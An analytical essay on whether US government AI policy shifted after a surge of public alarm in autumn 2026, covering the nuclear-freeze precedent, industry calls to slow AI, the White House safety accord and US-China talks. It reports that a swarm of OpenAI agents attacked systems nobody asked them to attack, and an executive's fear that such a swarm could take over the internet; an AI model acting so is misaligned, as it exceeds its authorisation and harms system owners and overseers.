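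*Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* again provides the best evidence that news can have this effect. People who read about a Chinese threat became more resentful of Asian Americans as well as more hawkish. The stories were about China in general, but a report that China is about to overtake the United States in military AI is also a threat story, and there is no obvious reason readers would react to it differently.

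Not all news about China does this. In another experiment, which its researchers described in The Diplomat (2025), about 2,000 Americans read short accounts of world events and then rated 18 fictitious job applicants of various ethnic backgrounds, all born in the United States. Accounts of China's domestic policies, such as its regulation of religion, did not affect how they rated any of the applicants.

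*Yellow Techno-Peril* recommends that journalists explain Chinese policy by political and economic interests instead of culture, and that they question whether "arms race" is the right term. Journalists could easily avoid talk of civilisations without depriving readers of information, but this might not be enough to prevent resentment. In the experiment with threat stories, resentment rose even when the country under threat was not the United States, so a carefully worded report about Chinese drones near Taiwan could have the same effect as a crude one about the AI race.

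## Whether governments act differently when public attention rises

Public alarm about AI rose sharply in the United States in September 2026, about seven weeks before the midterm elections. If leaders can ignore voters on AI only because few of them follow the issue, they should have behaved differently that autumn. They took several steps, but some were already under way before the alarm rose. Research on other issues and an earlier wave of alarm over nuclear weapons give some idea of how governments respond when public attention rises.

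### How often policy follows opinion

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, searched American polls from 1935 to 1979 for questions that pollsters had repeated in the same words. They found 357 cases in which opinion had shifted significantly, and checked whether policy had changed by a year after the later poll. It had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, in the opposite direction in 22%, and not at all in most of the rest. When policy moved, it therefore went the public's way about two times in three:

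43 / (43 + 22) ≈ 0.66

That is above the 0.5 expected by chance, but it leaves many exceptions. The match was closer when opinion had shifted a lot and when the issue was prominent. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003) reviewed later research and also concluded that salience increases the public's influence. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared 39 policies across the American states. State policy agreed with the majority of residents only about half the time, though more often on salient subjects.

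These studies probably make governments look more responsive than they are. Pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news, so researchers have little data on obscure ones such as chip licences. Politicians can also respond with words alone. Jacobs and Shapiro (2000) argued in *Politicians Don't Pander* that presidents and members of Congress often use polls to find appealing ways to describe policies they have already chosen.

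The public seems to have less influence over foreign policy. *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (Jacobs and Page, 2005) compared the views of American officials with those of business leaders, experts, union leaders and the public over almost three decades. Officials' views followed those of business leaders most closely and those of experts to some extent, while the public had little or no separate effect. A surge of attention to AI might therefore influence domestic safety rules more than negotiations with China.

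### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and each could verify that the other had stopped. The proposal was simple enough for town meetings to vote on, and many in New England did. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York to demand an end to the arms race. That November, freeze resolutions were on the ballot in nine states and passed in eight.

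Polls usually found that around seven in ten Americans favoured a nuclear freeze. As with AI, the majority depended on how the question was asked, and support fell sharply when pollsters asked people to suppose that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union stronger.

President Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze because he thought it would lock in a Soviet advantage and remove Moscow's reason to accept real reductions. In October 1982 he suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement's sincere supporters. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, but passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, after the Democrats gained seats in the midterms. The resolution would not have bound the president, and the Senate blocked it. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze.

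The freeze never became policy, but Reagan turned towards arms control. He proposed talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, and they opened in June. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles.

Historians and political scientists still disagree about whether the antinuclear movement caused the Reagan administration's turn toward arms control. Wittner's *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) credits protest in America and Europe with much of the change. Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) argues more narrowly that public pressure helped bring the administration into arms talks in 1982. Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) instead traces Reagan's conciliatory 1984 speech to his own fear of nuclear war, heightened by several events in autumn 1983, including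 a NATO exercise that Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Others credit Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, or the American military build-up.

Knopf's claim is the easiest to accept. The talks on long-range weapons opened while the antinuclear movement was at its strongest, and Reagan gave up little by agreeing to talk. The 1987 treaty came after most of the marches had ended, and it depended on a Soviet leader who was willing to sign. Public pressure may also have worked through Congress, where some members would vote for a new missile, the MX, only if the administration took a more flexible position in the talks. The precedent suggests that an alarmed public can get governments to talk much sooner than it can get them to accept limits.

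### The call to slow down

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September 2026. He said that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, according to Anderson Morris's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*. Another safety researcher at the company put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at 10%, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

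On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress in AI. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

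The essay proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver because an agreement among companies to limit progress could break competition law.

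Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI also backed the proposal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed work but the direction was right. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, called the risks overblown.

Pressure for a slowdown had been building inside AI companies. Stanciuc notes that in July, 1,134 of their employees signed a letter asking the government to create the means to pace development. The heads of rival companies first asked for a slowdown together in September, and politicians then had to respond.

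### The replies from Washington

President Trump responded to calls for an AI slowdown on 13 September in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI, wins", and that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports these remarks and the replies of two allies.

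House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. He said that rushing regulation through in an emergency session would lose the race, and he wanted companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, told AI companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", an argument that did not rely on China. He also thought their motives were partly selfish, since they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sacks suspected Anthropic's Dario Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals.

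Sacks's answer is harder to dismiss than the other two because he accepts that the danger may be real. Its weakness is that a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei asked for coordination for this reason, but competition law makes coordination risky without the government's permission.

Supporters of regulation also distrusted the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

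Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* on 15 September that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to pass anything before the midterms had essentially gone. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban the development of superintelligence was the most drastic proposal for restraint. It went well beyond Amodei's proposal, which would have let training continue.

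### From "hoax" to accord

Trump at first treated the alarm as an attack by his opponents. On 19 September he accused "Radical Left Democrats" of trying to destroy AI with hoaxes and announced an "AI Force" to prevent it, according to PTI's *China, US Hold 'Candid, In-Depth' Talks On Tariffs, AI Issues* (2026).

Ten days later he signed a one-page safety accord with the heads of AI companies. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team would check that the controls worked. An outside auditor would then test the safeguards, and a committee of independent board members would oversee the process. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and the same day he ordered the government to use that name.

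The accord has no legal force, though the text says it may make sense to turn its measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that six executives signed, including Amodei, Musk and Huang. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but didn't sign, although he had indicated support for Amodei's appeal two weeks earlier.

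The accord leaves out the main point of Amodei's essay, a limit on how fast companies may improve their models. Trump's argument about the race had not changed either. At the signing he said there would be "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place.

The administration had been working on safety before September. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which the government would evaluate advanced models. Officials finished the framework by their August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only the companies that might take part would learn the details.

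The government had also intervened in June, when it banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to rely on export control law because the country had no law specifically on AI safety. The ban restrained a company more than anything Trump signed in September, and it came before public alarm peaked. The clearest change between August and September was that the White House now wanted to be seen working on safety.

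### How the talks with China began

The US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI by early May, four months before Coxon resigned, according to a 6 May *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue when they met in Beijing on 13–15 May.

American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Little came of that meeting, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted an end to export controls. Later that year the two governments did agree that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

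The formal talks then stopped, but Chinese experts kept asking for them. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for their revival at Davos in January 2026, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The newsletter also quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who suggested two days before the Beijing summit that the countries set up ways to communicate about AI incidents. Xiao feared that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

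*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and other groups outside government control. He said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that China was interested in talking because the United States was ahead. The reasons the United States gave for the talks in May had little to do with slowing AI development.

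Bessent expected the first meeting within four to eight weeks, but it took about 18 weeks. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that the two sides were planning talks for September, before a visit by Xi on the 24th. They met in New York on 20 September. The surge of attention therefore did not start the dialogue or visibly bring it forward.

### New York, Washington and Shenzhen

At the New York talks, the United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Leaving them out removed the main obstacle of 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as part of the regular trade consultations.

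On 24 September, as the Washington summit opened, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi sounded more open to limits, saying AI must always remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026).

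The Trump-Xi summit established a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet's AI items included no limits on training, testing or deployment. Its other items included tariff cuts, coal purchases and the arrival of two pandas. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* called the summit "short on breakthroughs".

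Trump later told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, and that the two leaders hadn't spent much time on the subject, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that China also wanted to leave things as they were. Either China's position changed within two days or Trump changed his account to look tougher.

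The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account repeated Xi's phrase about human control. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks contained that promise. If both governments meant it, the promise would go well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it would be easy to abandon, because it is unwritten and only one side has described it.

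### Congress after the midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members take office in January, so the old Congress was still sitting in November and December.

By early December, Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models, but the proposals had become much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three. The SAFE AI Act is a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, and the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts come from Democrats. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would allow the government to block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model was released.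 Sanders's proposed ban is not among the bills that Hashim and colleagues treat as serious.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, so this is a considerable change in what members of Congress think they can propose. But WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* predicts that the bills will be hard to pass, partly because Trump resists anything that might hold the industry back. The Democrats are also divided over who should be in charge. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their work.

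The administration has gone beyond the September accord. Its SI Force, apparently the AI Force under a new name, has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Trump announced the force as a defence of AI against its critics, but it is now pressing companies to do something those critics had asked for. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

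Public attention to China seems to make Congress more competitive when the news raises fears of spying. In late January 2025 the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Within two weeks, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill to ban it from government devices, citing the risk that the Chinese government could obtain users' data.

### The votes on data centres

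On the day of the midterms, voters in many towns and counties decided directly whether to restrict data centres. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives a slightly higher total, with over 40 measures passed.

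These votes were far more effective than the alarm about superintelligence, and the strength of people's feelings explains little of the difference. A voter who wanted safety tests had to choose a candidate who also had positions on prices, immigration and much else. The candidate then had to win, find allies and get past a president who disagreed. A voter who opposed a data centre could vote against it directly. Opponents complained of higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which residents could expect to notice themselves, while the benefits of beating China would be spread over the whole country.

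Blocking one project barely affects the US lead in AI, so the argument about competing with China is weak in any single town. If hundreds of towns blocked projects, companies might have trouble building enough capacity, but no single town would be responsible. The nuclear freeze movement also used local votes, but its resolutions only asked the federal government to act, and it could refuse.

The near-unanimous results probably exaggerate national opposition to data centres, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. The results also don't measure attitudes to competition with China, since a resident can reject a data centre near her home and still want the United States to build more elsewhere.

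Congress has also moved faster on the local costs of data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal construction permits and protect households from the centres' electricity costs. Crowell & Moring note that senators had introduced the bill in September, so the local votes did not prompt it, although they may have helped it advance.

### Why the steps were modest

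Public pressure, company pressure, China's own aims and earlier plans could each explain what governments did. The dates help to separate them.

| Step | Earliest known plan or proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue on AI | Under discussion by 6 May | Agreed in mid-May, first held on 20 September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Chinese experts in May, the US government by 20 September | Agreed at the September summit |
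| Government evaluation of models | Executive order of 2 June | Complete by 3 August, unpublished |
| Accord with AI companies | White House meeting planned by 15 September | Signed on 29 September |
| Deadline for hiring outside auditors | Accord of 29 September | Set by early December, for 31 December |

Earlier plans almost fully explain the dialogue. They explain the incident channel less well, since neither Lawder nor Quartz mentioned one when reporting on the American plans in May and July. Public alarm may have encouraged the administration to add it. But the July attacks by OpenAI's agents gave officials a good reason to want a channel even if no voter had heard of the attacks, and Chinese experts had already suggested one. OpenAI also called for secure channels between governments, but its statement came out the week of the summit, probably too late to have inspired the American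 proposal.

China's aims help explain why the summit produced no limits. Its Foreign Ministry had dismissed the American executives' calls for a slower pace as "fear-mongering". A country that is behind has reason to suspect that a joint slowdown would keep it behind. Quartz reported in July that China wanted technical talks rather than political ones, and Xiao had called a sweeping agreement unrealistic. Xi could still gain from sounding responsible, since China was competing with the United States to lead international governance of AI. American voters had no obvious way to change these calculations. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

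Companies probably had the most influence on the accord. Its requirement for an outside auditor resembles the first step in Amodei's essay, although the accord does not require the auditor to have an employee's access. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord required. It may have suited other companies as a way to calm the public without a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord and the channel with China but asked for legislation that would include speed limits, so at least one signatory was not trying to prevent regulation.

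The evidence that public pressure influenced policy is mostly Trump's change of course. On 14 September he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except himself, and 15 days later he signed a safety accord in front of the press. In between, 48% of Americans told the Politico Poll that they wanted a pause, and his party was heading for a difficult election. After his party lost, he spoke of joint guardrails with China, and his administration set a deadline for auditors. He would have had little reason to do this in public if he thought people weren't paying attention.

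But people were alarmed partly because executives and researchers had warned them, and much of the pressure on Trump therefore began in the industry he was trying to protect. If the same warnings had come only from academics, voters might have paid less attention and the White House might have found the warnings easier to ignore. Public and company pressure together explain the accord better than either does alone, but nothing in the record shows which mattered more.

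### What the autumn suggests about low salience

If leaders are free to act as they choose because the public pays little attention, the surge in attention should have made it harder for them to refuse safety rules and riskier to hold talks with China.

Events in the autumn of 2026 give some support to the prediction about safety rules. Trump and Johnson still opposed regulation, but the White House moved from mockery to an accord and then to a deadline, and members of Congress proposed stronger bills than before. The changes were small and mostly voluntary, as the research on opinion suggests they would be after a few months of attention. The June ban on Anthropic's models shows that governments can also restrain companies when few voters are paying attention.

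The prediction about negotiations was less accurate. Trump met Xi twice while AI was in the news, and the two governments agreed on more in September than they had in May, with no backlash stopping them. Still, the talks began quietly in spring, as predicted, and produced a modest arrangement, which should be the easiest kind to defend. Trump's insistence that he had conceded nothing also suggests that he saw some danger in appearing soft. As a Republican who often talks about beating China, he could negotiate with less risk than a Democrat, much as Nixon could in the 1970s.

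A single episode cannot show whether public attention changes what governments do, because too much happened at once. AI agents attacked real companies, rival executives agreed with one another, an election approached and the president's party lost it. Any of these could have influenced the White House without a change in public attention. People were also alarmed mainly about the dangers of AI, and a scare about a Chinese breakthrough might have had the opposite effect on safety rules and negotiations. A better test would compare several surges of attention, including some with no election near, and look at what governments kept doing after the public lost interest.
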